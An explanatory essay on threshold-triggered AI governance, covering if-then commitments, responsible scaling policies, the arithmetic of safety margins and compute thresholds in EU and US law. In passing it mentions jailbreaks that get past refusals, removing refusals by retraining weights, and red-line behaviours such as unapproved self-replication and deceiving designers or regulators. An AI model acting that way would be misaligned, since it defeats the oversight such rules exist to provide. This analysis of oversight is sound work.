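# Thresholds as triggers in AI governance, and whether danger arrives at identifiable points

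## What a threshold-triggered rule is and what it takes for granted

Many company and government rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) require a developer to take specified actions when its system reaches a stated level. That level is the threshold, and the event or measurement that brings the duty into force is the trigger. Some rules base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. Others base it on what the finished system can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or on an estimate of how much harm it might cause.

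Threshold-triggered rules spread quickly from 2023, first in the voluntary policies of AI developers, then in an international agreement and in legislation. They are attractive because nobody has to restrict a technology before there is a reason to. They also rest on the assumption that danger begins at a point people can recognise before a system reaches it.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

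An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the model's development or release will be delayed if they are not. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, works through one in detail. Its trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He assumes this person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

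The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Either safeguard alone is of limited use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first signs that the tripwire is near.

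The rule depends on a test. The ideal test would recruit determined novices, give them basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out which steps novices need help with. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions in biology or chemistry. Cheaper tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser. A good score is weaker evidence, since the model may have memorised similar problems. Even a bad score counts only if the evaluators tried hard at elicitation, which means using prompts,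 tools, surrounding software or further training to draw out the most a model can do.

By then, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had put a commitment of this kind into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it could complete half of a list of tasks meant to show early signs of autonomous replication. It also counted if it could do either after extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training. Anthropic promised to test for this after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better training methods. It also promised to test every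 three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and tools.

Anthropic also designed the tests to fire early, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the level at which a test fires and the level of real concern. This leaves a margin even with a fourfold increase between tests. If a test would first fire at effective compute C, the worrying level is 6C. In the worst case, the developer tests just below C, gets no warning, and tests again just below 4C. The test then fires while effective compute is still about 1.5 times below the worrying level. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests before resuming; otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards for storing the weights were in place. If a model had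 already overshot, the company would lock down access to it and decide whether to delete the weights.

### Four kinds of trigger, and two stand-ins

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from two other kinds. One of these, the risk threshold, directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the chance that criminals use a given system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

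A capability threshold is a level of ability, specified in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Unlike all of these, a red line marks a capability, behaviour or use that is prohibited outright, whatever safeguards are in place. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the term for unacceptable capabilities but note that it has no universal definition. The best-known list, which Western and Chinese scientists drew up at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024, covers replication or self-improvement without human approval, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction,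 autonomous cyberattacks and deception of a system's designers or regulators. The list includes both capabilities and behaviours, which need different tests.

If harm is what matters, a risk threshold is the natural trigger, as Koessler and colleagues say, but risk is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body of the large developers, points out that aviation regulators set their limits from empirical data on failures they understand well. AI has little historical record, may fail in unprecedented ways, and causes harm through social settings that are hard to model. Capability became the compromise because it is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than computation is. According to the Forum, capability thresholds were the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks by February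 2025. Computation is an even cruder proxy, but a developer can count it exactly and forecast it before training begins.

Each substitution makes the threshold easier to measure but less accurate. Computation predicts capability only loosely, because better methods get more capability from the same amount of computation. Capability also predicts harm only loosely, because harm depends on who has access to the system and what defences they meet. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using computation to filter out models that need no closer look and capability to trigger safeguards, with an explicit limit on risk underlying both. Someone would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use a model of how harm comes about to work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit.

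Schuett and colleagues found roughly similar views in autumn 2024, when they asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that computation alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk had a mean score of 1.20, while the statement that there should be compute thresholds at all scored only 0.28. The mean was 0.00 for the statement that crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment, mainly because respondents distrusted the risk estimates. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, though some respondents volunteered doubts. They also find that developers often don't clearly explain why a system past a given capability threshold would be dangerous. Developers often fail to show how they got from a tolerable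 level of risk to a particular capability, which is the reasoning that justifies using the capability as a stand-in for risk.

### Where the form came from, and the case for it

The idea took shape over a few months in 2023. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), consulted developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic credited the group and the researcher Paul Christiano for the framework in its first policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, the group published its general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In it, the group asked developers to state which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, which protections they relied on, how they would test, what they would do if tests showed the protections were no longer enough, and how outsiders could check.

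Governments took up the language at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Twenty-seven nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In September, Karnofsky's paper recast the scheme as something regulators as well as companies could adopt. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis prompted by Anthropic's substantial rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

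Much of the original argument for threshold-triggered rules was that people who disagreed about AI risk could accept them. In 2023, some people wanted a moratorium on AI development and others thought the worry premature. METR observed that both groups could agree to the same conditional rule. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon expect the safeguards to apply soon, while people who don't expect them lose little beyond the effort of testing. The rule also avoids needless delay, because a model without the dangerous capability can go ahead.

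This is a strong argument, but it depends on a clear test. People who disagree about when a danger will come can agree on a condition only if they would also agree on whether it has been met. If the test leaves room for interpretation, they will have the same dispute again at a worse time, when a finished model is waiting for release. METR recognized part of this problem. It wanted evaluations that give early warning without constant false alarms, but wrote that nobody could be sure of building them.

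The planning argument is stronger. A developer that names the ability and the safeguard it requires gives its staff a deadline. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive reported that the company's security, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and other teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time. This preparation is useful even if the threshold is quite far from the right place, since better security for model weights helps whether the dangerous model comes a year early or a year late.

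METR and Karnofsky both thought voluntary promises would not be enough and wanted regulation to follow. They also allowed for clauses that would release a careful developer from its promises if reckless rivals pressed ahead.

### The assumption about where danger lies

A rule of this form works only if models become hazardous at a point that people can recognise beforehand. Amodei's summit remarks illustrate this assumption. He asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of sprouting a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost, and he described ASL-3 as "the point at which" models become operationally useful for catastrophic misuse. On this view, systems below a sharp critical point are tolerably safe, some particular system crosses it, and the task is to watch for that crossing.

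In the other picture, the critical period, when mistakes with advanced AI could be irreversible, is long and diffuse. Many systems each add a little to the danger. People hand over more decisions, attackers get somewhat better, and small failures accumulate, but no single model makes the difference. An inspector who tested every release might find each one acceptable and still miss the change. Early proponents of threshold-triggered rules did not claim to cover this. Anthropic's first policy covered only large-scale damage that a model causes directly. A footnote described broader societal processes as important but put them out of scope. Karnofsky wrote that if-then commitments may be a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, and that noticing and reacting may work better for those risks.

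A threshold can be useful even when danger rises gradually. The risk of a crash rises smoothly with the alcohol in a driver's blood, with no jump at the legal limit, but the limit still works if it is low enough and clear enough to enforce. Legislators could study drunk drivers before choosing that limit, whereas AI developers have to set thresholds at levels of capability that no system has reached. Anthropic conceded this when it contrasted its upper levels with the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist. A capability threshold must meet demanding requirements to work under those conditions, and the assumption behind it can fail in three main ways.

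It may be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky expected that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has a tripwire capability. A safety margin reduces the risk of late detection but makes this problem worse, because a test that triggers well before the danger also produces more false alarms. The developer must then either halt a product on inconclusive evidence or find reasons to discount its own test result.

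Abilities may also arrive unevenly. Amodei told the summit that the general trend of improvement is predictable, but that it is very difficult to say when a system will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He rightly gave this as a reason for frequent tests, but it is also a problem for Anthropic's sixfold margin. That margin is measured in effective compute, so it protects only if the dangerous skill grows fairly steadily as compute does. If the skill appears all at once between two tests, a margin of any size gives no early warning.

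A model may also cross a threshold after release, even if the developer doesn't change it, because users can find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it further. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a deployed model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers, look for serious risks among existing ones, and add safeguards in an emergency. The company expected its safety margin to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. These steps work only if the model still runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can carry out the duty that a later crossing triggers.

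## Six conditions a capability threshold must meet

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for capability thresholds and tried to supply the reasoning that developers' first thresholds lacked. The capability should have a plausible route to harm. Reducing that harm should require difficult safeguards, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as the risk looks plausible. The potential damage should be enormous, which for Karnofsky means a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The description of the capability should be precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test. Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

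These criteria mostly determine which capabilities should have a threshold. OpenAI's are similar. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A developer could satisfy either list with a trigger that fires too late or that nobody acts on, and Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement and accountability out of his paper. A capability threshold has to meet six conditions to work as a trigger. The failures in the table are hypothetical.

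| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Two assessors with the same evidence would agree on whether the model has crossed | A policy refers to "significant" help with a weapon, and two biologists disagree about whether saving a novice three weeks is significant |
| Measurement | Evaluators know how wrong the test can be, and in which direction | A model fails a hacking test because the evaluators gave it poor tools |
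| Margin | The trigger fires early enough for the developer to install safeguards | The test fires in March, the model becomes dangerous in June, and the safeguards are ready in September |
| Persistence | The verdict still holds after release | Users connect a cleared model to new software, and it completes tasks that it failed in testing |
| Coverage | Serious harm does not come by routes below or beside the line | A developer tests for help with pandemics while criminals use the model for fraud |
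| Response | Whoever declares a crossing can afford to, and others act on it | A company would have to cancel a launch while its rivals sell equally capable models |

The definition and measurement conditions come from the literature. Karnofsky asks for both, the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and the Frontier Model Forum lists how to tell whether a threshold has been crossed as an open question. The other four conditions are a synthesis. The Forum mentions that safeguards against the worst risks may need significant lead time, and Koessler and colleagues analyse a company's incentive to underestimate its own risks, but neither makes its point a condition for thresholds. The persistence condition draws on technical work about how models improve after training, and the coverage condition draws on the limits that Karnofsky and the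 developers set on their own lists.

### Definition and measurement

Karnofsky complained that the wording of the 2024 policies left too much room for interpretation. Google referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI to "meaningfully improved assistance". Such phrases did little harm while models were weak, because a model that failed easy questions was far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models do well on the easy questions, the outcome depends on what "meaningfully" means. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve developers' policies, reproduces OpenAI's 2025 wording, which is better in one respect. It defines assistance relative to the tools available in 2021, so assessors can at least agree on the baseline.

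A threshold needs more than an exact number. Magic, a developer of coding models, chose 50 per cent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as the score at which it would begin full tests for dangerous capabilities. Any two assessors would agree on whether a model has reached that score. But the benchmark covers ordinary programming, so Magic can use the score only to decide when to look more closely. The surveyed experts seem to have recognised that a number is not enough. Of all 98 statements, they agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a mean of 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2), while the statement that thresholds should be at least partly numerical scored only 0.62. They also agreed (1.20) that thresholds are open to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

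Karnofsky's own remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. To test persuasion, professional campaigners would use the model to try to change votes at a lower cost per vote than the best existing methods. Developers would rarely run limit evals, but would use them to design cheaper tests, each covering something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval.

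Even a model that passes a limit eval may be unable to cause the harm in the real world, but no practical test is left that could show this. Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. This is precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because nobody can rule out that the model has crossed it.

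These tests understate what a model can do, by an unknown amount. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, promises thresholds "we can measure". Yet according to the text that METR reproduces, it also treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Scores also change with test conditions, and in biology evaluators have already reached a point where they can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Survey respondents outside the private sector agreed strongly that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.46), while those in the private sector agreed much less strongly (0.67).

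### How large the margin must be

Suppose that capability doubles every d months, the developer tests every m months, and safeguards take L months to install. Suppose also that better elicitation after release multiplies a model's capability by g. In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger level just after a test. The developer learns of it m months later and needs another L months to install the safeguards. By then, capability has grown by a factor of 2^((m + L)/d), and users may get g times more out of the model than the evaluators did. The safety margin, meaning the level at which serious harm becomes possible divided by the level at which the trigger fires, must therefore satisfy:

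margin ≥ g × 2^((m + L)/d)

If tests run every three months, safeguards take six months to install and g = 2, the margin must be about 4.9 when capability doubles every seven months and about 9.5 when it doubles every four months. These numbers and the variations in the table, which all use g = 2, are illustrative.

| Months between tests (m) | Months to install safeguards (L) | Margin, doubling every 7 months | Margin, doubling every 4 months |
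|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 8.8 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Cutting a month from the time it takes to install safeguards helps as much as cutting a month from the interval between tests, and installation usually has more months to cut. The last row applies to a developer whose safeguards are ready when a test shows the threshold has been reached, and roughly to one that stops all further development and release until they are ready. A credible promise to pause therefore replaces a large safety margin, and a developer that drops the promise needs to set its trigger much lower to be equally safe.

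The model leaves out several things that would make the margin larger. It assumes smooth growth, although some abilities may appear suddenly. It treats the test as accurate, but if evaluators may underrate an AI system by a factor of 1.5, the 9.5 becomes about 14. It also assumes that everyone knows where serious harm begins and that the measured scale tracks it. L is a guess until someone has built the safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a real case in which the company had preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability while the company was still strengthening its safeguards.

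Few developers have written a margin into their policies as a number. The clearest example is Anthropic's sixfold gap of 2023. Growth between tests could reduce it to a factor of 1.5, which is less than the illustrative g alone. Anthropic's promise to pause and its lenient pass marks made up for some of this. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten (Davidson et al., *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). Version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, kept the fourfold trigger for new tests but extended the three-month interval to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect. That version required only that models be "sufficiently far below" the thresholds.

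Other developers mostly specify how often they test. Microsoft looks for signs of frontier capability at least every six months. The South Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Naver's sixfold figure resembles Anthropic's, but it sets the interval between tests. A developer that waited for a sixfold rise would use up all of Anthropic's 2023 margin before the test began.

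Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the logic of the formula. Google sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" but doesn't give its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a framework with nearly the same wording 25 per cent for its account of improvements after training, partly because the buffer needed more explanation. Google also says that it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the critical level. This is understandable, since nobody knows exactly what future models will require, but it makes L longer and harder to predict.

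### Whether the verdict lasts

The least certain quantity in the formula is g, because it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators setting compute thresholds could allow about an order of magnitude for future improvements of this kind. They also think such improvements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, which would limit g. They wrote in May 2024, before reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps, became common. Users can often get more from these models by using more computation on each run, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, so a buffer based on older techniques may be too small.

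Another option is to give each verdict an expiry date. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to believe their case for its safety no longer holds. Experts in the survey favoured tests at regular intervals (1.41) almost as much as tests before release (1.46). Repeated testing shortens the time a verdict can stay wrong. If a result is bad, Davidson and colleagues suggest restricting features or limiting how often people can use the model, though neither is possible once the weights are public.

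### Harm that comes by other routes

Karnofsky's bar for damage keeps his list of tripwires short, but the list covers fewer risks as a result. He uses fraud as an example of a capability that might not qualify, because early incidents would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps with the help of the same AI, before the losses became overwhelming. He may well be right about the eventual total, but under such a policy no trigger fires while the losses mount. Karnofsky also concedes that models below his tripwire for general cyber capability could pose significant risks.

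The developers' lists have similar gaps. Most of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only the Google DeepMind and NVIDIA policies name persuasion or manipulation as a risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that justification in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Google, by contrast, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in April 2026 for significant risks that may appear below its critical levels.

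More thresholds give better coverage but require more tests, and some routes to harm have no obvious threshold. One participant in the public consultation that accompanied the survey raised the case of many interacting AI agents, which may behave in ways that evaluators cannot easily predict from testing each one alone.

### Who declares a crossing, and who acts on it

A developer usually runs the tests, interprets them and bears the consequences of a positive result. A statement about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds ranked second of the 98 in the survey (1.54), and respondents also expected companies to downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They most firmly rejected the idea that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), and they wanted accredited third parties to check whether thresholds have been crossed (1.28).

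Koessler and colleagues explain how a company could bias an estimate without lying. When the estimate is uncertain and partly subjective, the company can steer it towards the answer it wants and still present it as plausible. They suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much the model helps with acquiring the pathogen, another how much it helps with releasing it, and so on.

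An honest developer may also bear the burden of safeguards alone. Google warns that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all developers of comparable models adopt them. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well they are safeguarded. OpenAI may likewise adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This makes some sense, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But Koessler and colleagues point out that if each company includes its competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A threshold would then restrain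 developers least when several approach it at the same time.

It is also unclear what should follow a declaration, and a precise threshold achieves little if the response to it is vague. The experts supported telling the company's board (1.20) and an independent public body (1.16). They were less supportive of pausing development and deployment when adequate safeguards are unavailable (0.83). The more general statement that capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development scored 0.50, with some of the widest disagreement in the survey. They also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, raises the same difficulty. It argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally give no level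 of assurance.

### The case for setting the line early

The main defence of capability thresholds is that a trigger only has to sit safely below the point of danger, not locate it exactly. Much of the uncertainty about definition, measurement and persistence then matters less, because a model well short of danger is safe on any reasonable reading. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claims that a system is safe, considers GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even in its case it is difficult to rule out that later additions will make a system dangerous. The paper concludes that developers must demonstrate a large safety margin, and that tests for dangerous capabilities can provide strong evidence of safety when they do.

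Such a margin may lead a developer to apply safeguards months before they are needed, but that is a small burden compared with a catastrophe. In the illustrative case, the formula gives a trigger that fires 13 months before the model would become dangerous without any improvement in elicitation if capability doubles every four months, and 16 months before if it doubles every seven. The safeguards are in place no later than nine months after the crossing. If the expected improvement in elicitation never comes, they are therefore at least four or seven months early, and up to three months earlier still if a test catches the crossing at once.

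But this assumes that the developer knows where danger begins. If the true level could be ten times lower than its best guess, the developer must lower the trigger by another factor of ten, which adds about 13 months of possibly needless safeguards at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. Setting the line early to allow for delays in testing and installation adds little burden, but setting it early to allow for ignorance about the danger itself adds a lot.

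How much those extra months matter depends on the safeguard. Better security for model weights inconveniences few users, but withholding a model, or training it to refuse most questions about biology, hinders researchers with legitimate uses for it. Karnofsky's test is whether the reduction in expected damage from safeguards outweighs their downsides, including the benefits they delay or restrict, and he calls this a high bar. The earlier the threshold, the more models it covers whose safeguards would fail this test. Koessler and colleagues see a similar bias in existing policies, because companies consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. They also worry about locking in premature safeguards, and would rather have regulators set the acceptable level of risk and let companies find better ways of meeting it.

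Frequent false alarms also change how people treat the alarm. Under Google's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may respond by moving the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. An alert that fires too soon does need recalibrating, but the company also benefits from moving it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the change was justified. The first version of OpenAI's framework had Low, Medium, High and Critical levels, and the 2025 version dropped Low and Medium. Mowshowitz acknowledged the argument that these two levels no longer had any effect, since every decent model would be at least Medium and everyone accepted the release of Medium-risk models. He still regretted losing them because they had helped people compare models and see how far each was from danger.

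A graded scheme avoids part of this burden by applying lighter safeguards at an early threshold and keeping the more burdensome ones for a later threshold, with closer testing in between. Google intends its new lower levels to work roughly like this, with safeguards in proportion to the risk. The more burdensome safeguards still need their own threshold, which must meet the same six conditions with less room for error.

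The defence also weakens as models improve, because it works only while useful systems remain well below the line. *Safety Cases* rates arguments that a model is unable to cause harm as weak on this point. A system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably already have some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself across the internet at a profit. No developer could then set the line below the dangerous capabilities and still have a general-purpose product that stays under it.

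## Training-compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold avoids most of the testing problems that a capability threshold creates, because nobody has to draw out what a model can do. The developer multiplies a few numbers and knows before training starts whether the finished model will cross the threshold. The European Union, California and New York have all put compute thresholds into law, and President Biden put one into an executive order in 2023.

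### How developers count

A language model learns its weights, also called parameters, from text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, training compute is roughly:

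C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrives at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

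DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active on any one token. Only active parameters require computation, so the estimate for its 14.8 trillion training tokens is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

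Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge. It may also leave out the training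 of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have slightly exceeded the threshold.

### The lines in American and European law

| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Status in October 2026 | What else decides who is covered |
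|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
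| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Size of the developer |

Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above its compute thresholds to the federal government. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had networking bandwidth above 100 gigabits per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations, the order's general threshold for training runs, in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

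The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", so its developer must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. It may argue that its model is an exception because the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses risks its developer has to manage.

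That definition compares a model with its rivals, and the Commission expects the required level to move as the best models improve. So despite the words "systemic risk", 10^25 FLOP is mainly a scope threshold, meaning that it sets who a rule covers rather than where danger starts. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which supports this reading. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges it to do so for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure. Biden's order would have covered ESM3 automatically, because its separate threshold for biological models was 10^23 FLOP.

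California and New York kept the American figure of 10^26. California's SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries things and learns from rewards) or other material change by the developer. It also requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. The governor signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

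### The unfinished revision in Brussels

The EU's threshold dates from the 2023 negotiations, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to change the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

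The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, mostly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. They did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list the compute threshold among the changes. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25.

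### When another company modifies the model

Many companies modify models that others built, and the AI Act does not specify when they become responsible for the result as its provider. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a company becomes the provider when its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. When a company becomes the provider by modifying a model in that class, the modified model belongs to the class as well.

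The Commission chose a relative measure because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. This makes sense for treating modifiers equally, but it produces odd results as a way to catch new dangers. To meet the criterion, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the model's original training compute. That is more than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and almost four times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Yet Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model much more capable for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

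### Why the count drifts away from ability

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, made the best-known early case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so fixed thresholds might soon be obsolete. Evidence since then has mostly strengthened her argument.

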